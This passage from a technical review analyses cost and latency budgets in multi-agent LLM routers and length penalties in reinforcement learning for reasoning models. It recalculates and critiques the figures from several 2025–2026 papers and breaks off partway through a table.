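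Cai and colleagues report gains of up to 10% under token budgets and 22% under latency budgets. The 10% figure matches the 10-point lead on MMLU. Under latency budgets, the largest lead over the best rival is 12.2 points, a relative gain of 20%.

AgentBalance's ablation tests are more informative. Removing the step that drops agents left accuracy on MATH at 75.8% but raised the cost of the test set from $0.50 to $0.82. On MMLU, it raised accuracy by half a percentage point and cost by 79%. Choosing the pool at random cut MATH accuracy to 71.3% at a cost of $0.30, whereas AgentBalance scored 73.3% with a budget of $0.17.

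### Where the budgets came from

On all three benchmarks, AgentBalance's score at each of the four token budgets is identical, to two decimal places, to its score at the corresponding latency budget. This is not true of any competing method.

The budgets probably explain it, because Cai and colleagues seem to have set them to match AgentBalance's own cost and latency. The appendix lists the budgets without giving a reason for the values, but the third pair for MMLU is $0.32 and 63 seconds, and in the tests of separate parts the full system cost $0.315 and took 63.5 seconds. For MATH, the third pair is $0.50 and 100 seconds, and the system cost $0.496 and took 99.3 seconds.

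The comparison then uses the budgets at which AgentBalance has a configuration, and estimates the rivals' scores by drawing straight lines between their own points. Between two measured configurations this is fair, or even generous, because it assumes that an operator can mix them. It breaks down below a rival's cheapest configuration. At token budgets of $0.07, $0.13 and $0.32, MasRouter scores 15.2%, 28.2% and 69.4% on MMLU. Each score is about 217 points per dollar, so all three lie on a straight line through zero, which is equivalent to answering some queries with MasRouter's cheapest configuration and leaving the rest blank. The lowest score is below the 25% that random guessing would give on a four-option test.

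MasRouter's low scores therefore mean that Cai and colleagues tested no MasRouter setting that cheap. AgentPrune's scores at the two tightest latency budgets on MMLU, 32.6% and 71.3%, also lie close to such a line. The loosest budgets, where most leads are a point or two, better indicate what an operator would gain.

The transfer test has a similar weakness. The frontier improved markedly when Cai and colleagues added three new models without retraining, but two of the three were DeepSeek models, which they priced at half the provider's actual rate to simulate a cheaper supplier.

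### A cost reward between 0 and 1

Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, train a language model with 3 billion parameters to act as the router. It reasons about a question, may send parts of it to other models up to four times, and then writes the answer. Its reward is

R = R_format + (1 − α)·R_outcome + α·R_cost.

R_format is −1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise, and a broken format also cancels the other two terms. R_outcome is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly. R_cost falls as the called model gets larger and writes more tokens, and Zhang and colleagues normalise it to between 0 and 1.

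A single α is convenient, but it doesn't directly show the price of an error. Suppose the normalisation gives 1 to a free call and 0 to the most expensive possible call, which costs M dollars. Saving M dollars is then worth α, and a correct answer is worth 1 − α, so the price of an error is M·(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.2 and M = 2 cents, that is 8 cents. As with other normalised costs, adding a more expensive model raises M and therefore the price of an error.

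Under this formula, if α is above 0.5, a free wrong answer scores higher than the most expensive correct one, whether M is a fraction of a cent or several dollars.

R_cost also counts only the tokens that the called models write, not the text they read or the router's own reasoning. This omission matters little for a short question but much more for agents with long histories.

Zhang and colleagues set α to zero in their main experiments unless they specify otherwise. The main results therefore show how accurate the router becomes when the reward does not penalize the cost of calls, and they are not evidence that the cost reward finds a good trade-off.

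### Why latency is not a second kind of cost

AgentBalance's tests show a difference between its two weights, which look symmetrical. When Cai and colleagues replaced the learned connections with dense ones on MMLU, latency rose from 63.5 to 88.6 seconds, while cost barely changed, from $0.315 to $0.319.

Every call adds to the bill, whether it runs alone or alongside others. Parallel calls overlap in time, so only the slowest chain of dependent calls delays the answer. Engineers call this chain the critical path. In symbols,

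C = sum of c(o) over all calls o,

T = the largest sum of t(o) along any chain of dependent calls,

where c(o) is the cost of a call and t(o) its running time.

In a hypothetical team, a planner works for 5 seconds, three solvers then work in parallel for 20, 10 and 6 seconds, and a judge picks the best answer in 4 seconds. The calls take 45 seconds in total, but the user waits 5 + 20 + 4 = 29 seconds. Removing the 6-second solver saves money but no time. Speeding up the slowest solver from 20 to 8 seconds saves only 10 seconds instead of 12, because the 10-second solver then becomes the slowest.

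Parallel calls can still cause delay when their running times vary. Suppose each solver independently takes 10 seconds nine times in ten and 60 seconds otherwise. One solver takes 15 seconds on average, but a judge that waits for five of them waits about 30 seconds on average, because at least one of the five is slow 41% of the time. Since agent latency has a long tail, adding a parallel agent usually adds some delay in practice.

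### Credit along the critical path

Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, build this distinction into the training reward. Their system, LAMaS, assembles a team from ready-made operations, such as writing a solution, running tests or voting among several answers. It minimises a weighted sum of latency and cost while aiming for a quality floor S₀. The reward for a query is

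R = λ_S·S/S₀ − λ_t·T − λ_c·C,

where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A dual update raises λ_S when accuracy is below the floor. The other two weights stay fixed.

AgentBalance gives every choice the same reward, but LAMaS reduces the latency penalty for operations off the critical path. LAMaS weights each operation's penalty by the length of the longest chain through that operation, divided by the length of the critical path, T. Operations on the critical path therefore have a weight of 1 and receive the full penalty.

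In the invented team, the 20-second solver gets a weight of 1, the 10-second solver 19/29 = 0.66 and the 6-second solver 15/29 = 0.52. The 6-second solver still receives about half of the penalty, although removing it would not make the answer arrive sooner. The planner and the judge belong to every chain, so their time raises the weights of the two faster solvers. The longer these shared stages take, the closer the solvers' penalties are to equal.

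A second component acts while the team is running. Each time an operation finishes, a small network uses the number of completed operations and how much their answers agree to predict whether stopping now would earn a higher reward than finishing. If so, the component usually cancels the operations that have not started. On HumanEval, this cut the average wait from 24.5 to 21.0 seconds. An ideal stopping rule would have cut it to 18.8.

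### How much the latency term contributes

Shi and colleagues tested LAMaS with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and compared it with three other trained systems. LAMaS was 55.6% to 75.6% faster than MaAS, the most accurate of them, and slightly more accurate on all four benchmarks. They also trained it without the latency weight, and with a plain latency term but no floor, no credit along the critical path and no early stopping:

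| Benchmark | MaAS | No latency weight | Plain latency term only | Full LAMaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.4%, 48.1 s | 93.6%, 15.8 s | 91.9%, 15.5 s | 93.7%, 11.7 s |
| HumanEval | 93.4%, 47.3 s | 95.7%, 35.6 s | 93.1%, 31.8 s | 95.4%, 21.0 s |
| MATH | 52.7%, 109.9 s | 53.2%, 35.3 s | 52.0%, 34.3 s | 53.3%, 28.4 s |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 65.4%, 49.1 s | 66.3%, 22.5 s | 60.9%, 20.9 s | 66.3%, 14.8 s |

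Most of LAMaS's headline saving over MaAS comes from changes other than the latency weight. On MATH, LAMaS took 81 seconds less than MaAS, and it saved 75 of those seconds even with the weight set to zero. Adding the weight still makes LAMaS 19% to 41% faster at about the same accuracy, which is a large gain.

The plain latency term did badly, reducing latency by 2% to 11% and lowering accuracy by 1.2 to 5.4 points compared with having no latency weight. This supports a more careful approach, but the experiment removed three components at once. Removing only the critical-path credit increased latency by 9% to 12% and lowered accuracy by about one point. Removing only early stopping increased latency by 17% to 21% and hardly affected accuracy.

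No variant removes only the accuracy floor, and there is reason to doubt that the floor had much effect. Its weight, λ_S, starts at 1 and changes after every four problems by 0.01 × (1 − accuracy/S₀). HumanEval has 33 training problems, and training goes through them four times, so λ_S changes about 33 times. Even if accuracy had stayed 10% below the floor throughout, λ_S would have risen only to about 1.03. Shi and colleagues report that accuracy hovered around the floor during training, but this could equally have happened with a fixed weight that was about right.

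A sweep of the latency weight on HumanEval also suggests this. With the weight at 0.05, ten times the default of 0.005, the wait fell to 11.3 seconds and accuracy to 93.9%, compared with 95.7% without a latency weight. An effective accuracy floor should have prevented this drop if it is real, but the gap is only two or three of the 131 test problems.

LAMaS's default weights are λ_t = 0.005 per second and λ_c = 3 per dollar. They price an hour of waiting at $6, close to what fast mode costs, and an error on HumanEval at about 35 cents. On a typical HumanEval query, the latency penalty is 0.105 and the cost penalty is 0.004, so cost has almost no influence on the choice. LAMaS still costs less than half as much as MaAS because it runs fewer operations.

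On MATH, a single call that reasons step by step scored 51.2% in 21 seconds for 0.1 cents, while the LAMaS team scored 53.3% in 28 seconds for 0.29 cents. For each error it avoids, the team uses an extra 9 cents of tokens and about 360 more seconds. If a second of waiting is valued at one cent, the team is worth using over the single call only when an error costs more than about $3.70. On MMLU-Pro, the threshold is 91 cents.

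The same group's later paper, *TAMAS* (2026), presents LAMaS as a platform that other agent frameworks can call. The group also trained two of the rival systems, GDesigner and AgentDropout, with LAMaS's reward and added its early stopping. Both systems kept their own way of building teams, and their latency fell by 27% to 39% while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Dividing quality by time

Subtracting latency has another risk, which is that a useless answer can win by being fast. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, study a router that chooses among providers of the same service, such as three web search companies. The usual additive reward is α·u − (1 − α)·z, where u is the quality of the answer between 0 and 1, and z is the waiting time divided by a reference time, capped at 1. They use 1.5 seconds as the reference.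 Their alternative is the ratio

V = u / (1 + waiting time / reference time).

A provider with no quality scores zero however fast it is. The table applies both scores to four providers. The first two come from an example by Chu and colleagues, and the last two are invented:

| Provider | Quality | Wait | Additive, α = 0.4 | Additive, α = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and poor | 0.10 | 0 s | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
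| Slow and decent | 0.65 | 1.5 s | −0.34 | 0.485 | 0.325 |
| Fast and mediocre | 0.50 | 0 s | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Slow and excellent | 0.95 | 1.5 s | −0.22 | 0.755 | 0.475 |

With α = 0.4, the additive reward ranks the fast but poor provider above the slow but decent one, and the ratio reverses this order. But at α = 0.4, one second of waiting counts as much as a correct answer, which is a trade-off hardly any operator would choose. Any α above 0.65 gives the right order.

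The ratio ranks the last two providers wrongly. It puts the mediocre one higher, although an operator whose errors are expensive would gladly wait 1.5 seconds to cut them from 50% to 5%. The additive reward with α = 0.9 ranks this pair correctly. Doubling the reference time to 3 seconds would also correct the ratio, so the operator still has to choose an exchange rate between quality and latency, now by setting the reference time.

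Chu and colleagues derive the ratio from the long-run rate at which a provider delivers quality, assuming each call takes one fixed unit of time plus the wait. The ratio suits a service that handles calls one at a time, so that a slow call delays the next. It is less suitable when one user is waiting for one answer and the servers have spare capacity.

Chu and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need multi-step reasoning, the router chose among a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (64% correct), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model (52%) and a fast search-based provider (12%). The ratio-based router was about 18 points more accurate than a load-aware router without the ratio, which sent too many questions to the search provider. When they tried five values of α for the additive rewards, the best additive router reached 58.9%, against 59.8% for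 the ratio, at almost the same latency. Most of the 18 points therefore came from a badly set weight and from the load-aware router's lack of information about each question. The ratio's practical advantage is that it did well without tuning. On the web search providers, doubling or halving the reference time changed its score by less than 0.3 points.

In these experiments, the router used stored answers and simulated waiting times. In a live test with 30 questions, one search provider was clearly the best, and the router did no better than always using it.

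### Choosing configurations in the serving system

The methods above treat the model provider's speed and price as given. *Murakkab* (Chaudhry, Choukse and colleagues, 2026), a system built by researchers at MIT and Microsoft, chooses the hardware as well as the models to meet each request's target for accuracy, latency or cost. The developer describes the steps of a task without naming models or processors.

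It first measures each workflow's accuracy and token use under different settings, and each model's speed, energy use and cost on different chips. Every hour, a mixed-integer linear program then picks the cheapest combination that meets all the targets with the chips available. Such a program optimises a linear objective when some unknowns, such as the number of copies of a model, must be whole numbers. An operator can have it minimise energy instead, or maximise accuracy within a cost budget. Because this kind of program applies the limits directly, it has no penalty weights to set and can find configurations that no weights would select, such as C in the four-configuration example.

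Chaudhry and colleagues ran a video question-answering workflow and a code-writing workflow over 24 hours of demand. They compared Murakkab with a hand-made setup in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents:

| System | GPUs | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 2,568 | 82.1 MWh | $211,700 |
| LangGraph with automatic scaling | 2,472 | 80.6 MWh | $112,300 |
| Murakkab, each workflow separately | 1,164 | 27.7 MWh | $57,200 |
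| Murakkab, sharing models across workflows | 912 | 22.1 MWh | $47,200 |

Their headline figure, a cost up to 4.3 times lower, is close to the ratio between the last row and the first. For the many operators who already scale their hardware with demand, the second row is the better comparison, and the saving is 2.4-fold. The LangGraph setup also used only one model, Gemma 3 27B, and missed the latency targets of some requests. The demand data came from ordinary chat and coding requests to Microsoft's Azure service in 2024, because no public record of agent traffic existed.

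Large savings also came from relaxing the accuracy target. For code generation, lowering it from 91.4% to 88.9% cut the cost about 8.7-fold, from $820,000 to roughly $94,000, mainly because Murakkab could switch from a reasoning model to Gemma. If the day's demand were a million requests, keeping the higher target would cost the operator about $29 for each error avoided, a price that customers who ask for the "best" tier don't see.

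Minimising energy alone can also waste money. Chaudhry and colleagues set Murakkab to minimise energy and gave it access to increasing numbers of H100 chips, which use less energy than the older A100s for the same work but cost more. The first 100 lowered both the energy use and the bill. The next 400 saved another 6.8 MWh but added $23,000, or $3.38 per kilowatt-hour saved, many times the usual price of electricity. An operator who minimises energy therefore also needs a cost limit.

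Murakkab also uses the slack in steps off the critical path. In one test, it had to check a student's code from a video within 30 seconds. One branch extracted the solution from the video while another wrote a reference solution. With speech recognition and object detection both on GPUs, the job met the time limit but needed six GPUs. Moving both to CPUs cut that to four but exceeded the time limit, because object detection became too slow. Murakkab moved only speech recognition, which runs alongside other steps, and met the limit with five GPUs.

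## What happens when a model is trained with a penalty on length?

Routers and team builders work with models that others have trained. A developer can instead train a model on the scalarised reward, so that it learns to write less.

### Training on checkable answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, such as competition mathematics. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, traces this recipe to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Many developers use a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage,

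A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

As in AgentBalance's training, the update then favours attempts with a positive advantage and discourages the rest.

Length can enter the reward in several ways. An always-on penalty subtracts a weight times the number of tokens from every attempt. A correct-only penalty applies to right answers, while wrong ones earn 0 at any length. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, were among the first to train models to reach correct answers with short reasoning. A cut-off gives 0 to any attempt that exceeds a token limit. With a weight of 0.0001 per token and a limit of 2,500 tokens, four invented attempts at one problem earn:

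| Attempt | Always-on penalty | Correct-only penalty | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Only the always-on penalty gives the wrong answers different scores, and the shorter one scores higher. Under the cut-off, the long correct answer scores no higher than a wrong one.

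### The weight at which giving up wins

Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, derive a limit on the weight. If a problem needs L tokens, a correct answer earns 1 − λL. A model that gives up writes almost nothing, gets the answer wrong and earns about 0. Solving the problem is therefore worthwhile only if

λ < 1/L.

The solvability bound is the largest penalty weight per token at which a correct answer still earns a non-negative reward. If a correct answer earns 1 before the penalty, the bound is 0.002 for a problem that needs 500 tokens and 0.0001 for one that needs 10,000. At a weight of 0.002, a correct 10,000-token answer would earn −19.

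The bound of 1/L on λ holds when the model succeeds every time it tries. If it succeeds with probability p, an always-on penalty gives an expected reward of p − λL, so the bound drops to p/L. For a 10,000-token problem that the model solves 30% of the time, that is 0.00003. A correct-only penalty gives p·(1 − λL), so the bound stays at 1/L however often the model fails. This is a good reason to prefer the correct-only penalty for hard problems.

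Under GRPO, even a tiny weight on length puts full pressure on problems that the model always solves, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When every attempt in a group is right, the rewards differ only through length, so halving the weight halves both the differences and the standard deviation and leaves the advantages unchanged. Feng and colleagues conclude that no single weight suits every problem, arguing that a weight that is safe for hard problems puts negligible pressure on easy ones. They are right about the danger to hard problems, but their claim about easy ones overlooks GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

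In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with GRPO and a plain length penalty. Both models lost the most accuracy on the easiest benchmark, GSM8K. The first model's answers there shrank from 1,683 to 421 tokens and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. The second model's answers shrank from 1,700 to 224 tokens and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, a hard competition for American school students, the first model gained 1.4 points of accuracy and the second lost 3.6.

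### A weight that priced errors too low

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, with an always-on penalty of 0.005 per token. It served as a baseline for their own method, which replaces parts of the written reasoning with compact internal vectors. The table adds the weighted sum (accuracy minus 0.005 times length), calculated from their figures:

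| Benchmark | Before training | After 50 steps | Sum before | Sum after 30 steps | Sum after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9%, 78.4 tokens | 35.6%, 29.4 tokens | 0.147 | 0.175 | 0.209 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 64.3%, 40.1 tokens | 54.3%, 16.6 tokens | 0.443 | 0.479 | 0.460 |
| MultiArith (short arithmetic problems) | 97.8%, 41.3 tokens | 83.9%, 17.7 tokens | 0.772 | 0.784 | 0.751 |
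| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 15.3%, 97.3 tokens | 8.1%, 39.5 tokens | −0.334 | −0.177 | −0.117 |

Xie and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as evidence that a length penalty on written reasoning is not enough. On GSM8K, however, training did increase the objective it was set up to maximize. Losing 18.3 points of accuracy lowered the objective by 0.183, while using 49 fewer tokens raised it by 0.245. With a penalty below about 0.0037 per token, the same changes would have lowered the objective overall.

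With a length penalty of 0.005 per token, training treats one error as equal to 200 extra tokens. Those tokens cost 0.4 cents at Opus 5.5's output price, and far less from a 1-billion-parameter model. Hardly any business would accept an extra error to save that amount.

The weight was also well within the solvability bound, which for a 78-token solution is 0.0128, or 0.0069 allowing for the model's 54% success rate. Staying within the bound keeps a model from resorting to empty answers, but it doesn't keep the model from cutting useful steps. To prevent that, a developer has to compare the weight with the accuracy lost per token removed. On GSM-Hard the weight was three times the bound, and an empty answer would have scored higher than the model did at any stage.

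On MultiArith, training shortened the model's answers so much that its score on the training objective fell. Between steps 30 and 50, the model used 10 fewer tokens, which raised the score by 0.05, but lost 8.3 points of accuracy, which lowered it by 0.083. The model had probably learned to shorten its answers on longer problems and then did the same on problems where there was little to cut.

Xie and colleagues trained their own method using a correct-only penalty with twice the weight. It solved 46.5% of GSM8K problems with 32 tokens of written reasoning, while the baseline solved 35.6% with 29. Because the form of the penalty changed along with the method, we can't tell from this comparison how much the internal vectors contributed.

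Another version used a dual update to keep about 73% of the reasoning positions in compressed form. Across four benchmarks, it averaged 63.9% accuracy with 11.9 tokens. Training on accuracy alone gave 63.7% with 24.3 tokens, so here the constraint halved the length without reducing accuracy.

### Reward collapse

A model can also train well for hundreds of steps before its responses rapidly become shorter and less accurate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this reward collapse in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model from Alibaba, for 1,200 steps using GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. Correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. Wrong answers had a separate length term with weight β, so at β = 0 length affected the reward only for correct answers. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition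 problems. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

| Step | β = 0, run 1 | β = 0, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
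| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Every run that applied the length penalty to wrong answers collapsed, and so did one of the two runs that applied it only to correct answers. Two of the runs that later collapsed had the best trade-off at step 400, when they had cut tokens by about half and lost one point of accuracy. A developer who tested often and stopped training then would have had a good model.

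This table alone is weak evidence against penalising wrong answers. If correct-only training collapses half the time, three runs in a row would collapse by chance one time in eight. Lee and colleagues' wider comparison is stronger evidence, though the methods it compares also differ in other ways. All eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that had no such term or used a fixed threshold.

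Lee and colleagues propose two mechanisms:

- **Pressure on wrong answers.** In a group with both right and wrong attempts, the length term steadily pushes the wrong ones to be shorter. If every attempt is wrong, length is all that separates them, and the normalisation magnifies small differences. On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 2.8% of groups.
- **Over-compression of right answers.** The brevity bonus favours the shortest correct attempts. In some runs their lengths shrink too far early on, and the same magnification then takes over.

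Dividing by the standard deviation caps the advantages in such groups, so the paper is wrong to say that they grow without limit as the lengths converge. With two attempts they are always +1 and −1, and with 16 none can exceed about 3.9. The problem is that they don't shrink as the lengths converge. A difference of five tokens can move the model as much as a difference of 5,000, and in an all-wrong group a β of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.10. This fits the table, where the model trained with the largest β was the last to collapse.

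By the same arithmetic, the second mechanism looks more important. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 attempts right in 44% of groups, and in those groups it learns only from length. All-correct groups are therefore likely to be much more common than all-wrong ones.

The paper also contradicts itself about whether longer wrong answers are penalized more or less. The printed reward subtracts β·(1 − ℓ/L) from a wrong answer, where ℓ is its length and L is the limit of 8,192 tokens. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.88β and one of 7,000 tokens only 0.15β, so longer wrong answers score higher. The analysis uses a reward of −βℓ, which has the opposite effect. Only the training code can show which reward was used. If it was the printed one, training favored longer wrong answers, and the collapses with β above zero must have had another cause, most likely the brevity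 bonus. If it was the one in the analysis, the printed formula is a misprint. Another run is unaffected by this question because it subtracted 0.3·ℓ/L from every attempt, right or wrong. It ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers. It measures length against a budget that follows the model's recent average, and it lowers the bonus when accuracy drops by more than two points. ACOER reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before, but accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. This is not yet strong evidence of stability, because it comes from a single run and a plain correct-only reward also remained stable in one of two runs. Lowering the bonus also has no effect on groups in which every answer is correct, because the weight cancels there.

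They also found that the share of groups whose attempts all earned the same reward is a useful warning sign of collapse. It passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell in collapsing runs and stayed below 35% in stable runs.

### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Since hard problems tolerate only small weights, several groups make the penalty depend on the problem. Feng and colleagues estimate difficulty from the pass rate ρ, the share of attempts in the group that are right. Their reward is

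R = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (1 − cos(πρ/2))·P,

where P runs from 0 for the shortest attempt in the group to 1 for the longest. The weight is 1 when every attempt succeeds, 0.29 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.08 at 25% and zero when all attempts fail. As long as any attempt fails, even the longest correct answer earns more than every wrong one. The reward therefore avoids the problem behind the solvability bound, which applies to raw token counts.

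PACE also protects the start of the reasoning. For the first 100 training steps, the original model generates the opening of each answer. This opening is 512 tokens long at first and shrinks to zero. Feng and colleagues added this protection because a uniform penalty had cut one solution from 258 tokens to 28 and removed steps that the answer needed.

On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, PACE cut average length over four mathematics benchmarks by 55.7% and raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.5%. Without the difficulty scaling, accuracy on MATH-500 was 80.2% instead of 93.1%, at almost the same length. Without either protection, the model solved 96% of the easiest problems and 7% of the hardest. Accuracy fell most on the hard problems, unlike in Peng and colleagues' tests, so which problems are at risk seems to depend on the details of the training.

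PACE is also an exception to Lee and colleagues' rule, because it penalises the length of wrong answers and did not collapse. One likely reason is that the penalty's weight drops to zero in groups where every answer is wrong, which is where the normalisation does the most damage.

Peng and colleagues identify a related fault, which they call dilution of the length baseline. Under a correct-only penalty, wrong attempts earn 0 and lower the group's mean, so the update compares a correct answer's length with ρ times the average correct length instead of the full average. If half the attempts succeed at 4,000 tokens each, a typical correct answer looks 2,000 tokens too long. Algebra gives a simpler reading. Before normalisation, the average advantage of a correct answer is

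(1 − ρ)·(1 − λL),

where L is now the average correct length. The penalty shrinks the reward for being right by the factor 1 − λL, which reaches zero exactly at the solvability bound. With λ = 0.0001 and 4,000-token answers, 40% of the signal is gone.

One fix compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the penalty by the pass rate. The model that began at 65.0% accuracy and 6,612 tokens reached 68.5% and 4,908 tokens with this fix, compared with 64.6% and 4,747 tokens with a plain penalty.

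*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the length of an answer as the sign of a problem's difficulty. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus that falls with a power of its length, for instance 4 divided by the square root of the length. Cutting an answer from 800 tokens to 400 adds 0.059 to the reward, but cutting one from 16,000 to 8,000 adds only 0.013. A correct answer always earns more than 1, so a short wrong answer never earns more than a long correct one. Training also subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so small bonuses stay small. The 7-billion-parameter model cut its answers on GSM8K from 1,629 tokens to 218, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024 it used 29% fewer tokens and scored a point higher.

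Reasoning models rarely write short answers on their own, so training has few examples to reward. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore interrupt some attempts partway and prompt the model to answer at once. In a trial without any training, a model that kept only the first three quarters of its reasoning still solved over 90% of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning. With half the reasoning it solved about three quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. Much of the later reasoning on any one problem is redundant, but cutting all reasoning by the same fraction still loses correct answers.

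### Is the optimiser at fault?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that elaborate penalties are unnecessary. This NVIDIA group used the simplest one, a cut-off at 4,000 tokens, and attributed earlier losses of accuracy to poor optimisation. They made three changes to the training:

- **Normalising over the whole batch.** A cut-off makes rewards noisy, because it suddenly turns long correct answers into failures. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own gave about 3 points more accuracy at a similar length.
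- **Looser clipping.** GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. Liu and colleagues found that the limit often blocked words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", with which the model starts a new line of thought. They raised the limit so that the model would keep exploring.
- **Dropping one-sided groups.** Early in training, all 16 attempts failed on about half of the problems, mostly because they ran over the limit. Later, all 16 succeeded on nearly 40%, and the model kept shortening its answers on those. Liu and colleagues discarded both kinds and drew new problems.

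The two models they tested became much shorter and slightly more accurate on all five mathematics benchmarks. The averages cover all five:

| Model | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Accuracy on MATH | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 10,499 | 2,466 (−77%) | 84.3% → 87.0% | 29.8% → 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 7,747 | 2,405 (−69%) | 93.6% → 94.2% | 55.4% → 55.6% |

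Liu and colleagues also tried other penalties with this recipe, but these only moved the model along the frontier between accuracy and length. A difficulty-aware version, which halves the limit on problems the model usually solves, shortened the larger model's answers by another 10% but lowered its AIME score from 55.6% to 53.9%.

The recipe worked less well on a stronger model, NVIDIA's own 8-billion-parameter Nemotron. Its answers became 54% shorter, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues suspect that public training problems are too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model, and answers were still 46% shorter. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so neither the drop nor the recovery is certain.

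With shorter answers, the 7-billion-parameter model took 23.7 seconds per request on one GPU instead of 93.4. It could write 256 answers to a question in 85.4 seconds, less time than the original model needed for one. For 83% of the AIME problems, at least one of the 256 answers was right. This helps only if the operator can tell which answer is right, for instance by running tests on code.

### What would decide between them

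The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues found that the shape of the penalty determines whether training collapses, but they left GRPO unchanged, while Liu and colleagues found that the shape hardly matters once GRPO is repaired. Both teams attribute the problem largely to normalisation within each group, and DLER removes the groups in which a penalty's weight cancels out. DLER's cut-off is also a fixed threshold, the kind of penalty that Lee and colleagues found stable.

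The best test would be to train Qwen3-1.7B with DLER's three changes and each of Lee and colleagues' rewards, using several runs of at least 1,200 steps per reward. If the runs with always-on penalties did not collapse, the optimiser would be the main cause of collapse. If they still collapsed, the main cause would be the penalty on wrong answers.

Training length matters because the DLER runs lasted 450 steps, and collapse in the study by Lee and colleagues began after step 400. The steps are not equivalent, though, because DLER used batches of 512 and Lee and colleagues used very small ones. The small batches could also have made their training less stable.

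The claim that a length penalty shortens answers "without loss" also needs to be tested against the same training with no penalty. Reinforcement learning often raises accuracy and shortens answers even without one. In Lee and colleagues' study, training on accuracy alone cut tokens by 26% with no change in accuracy. Comparing the penalized model only with the untrained model therefore attributes gains from the training itself to the penalty.

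The effect can be large, as the results of *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) show. They are averages over six benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Rewards for the answer and the steps, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Same, with a fixed penalty per step | 42.7% | 2,930 |
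| Same, with an adaptive penalty | 46.5% | 4,367 |

The fixed penalty lowers accuracy by 3 points compared with the same training without it, although accuracy does not appear to fall relative to the untrained model. The adaptive penalty cuts length by a third with no apparent loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues mainly compare DLER with untrained models, so its cut-off could reduce accuracy more than that comparison suggests.

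Almost all of these studies also train on mathematics and score only the final answer. In Feng and colleagues' runs, the share of reasoning steps devoted to verification fell from 14.0% to 9.8%, a change that lowers the reward only if the answer becomes wrong.

### One model with several effort levels

A developer can also use length penalties to make one model work at several operating points. Suppose that a model can reach 70% accuracy with 1,000 tokens, 80% with 3,000 and 84% with 10,000. These figures are invented, as are the weights:

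| Training weight per token | Length with the highest reward | Implied price of an error | The same at $20 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | $0.20 |
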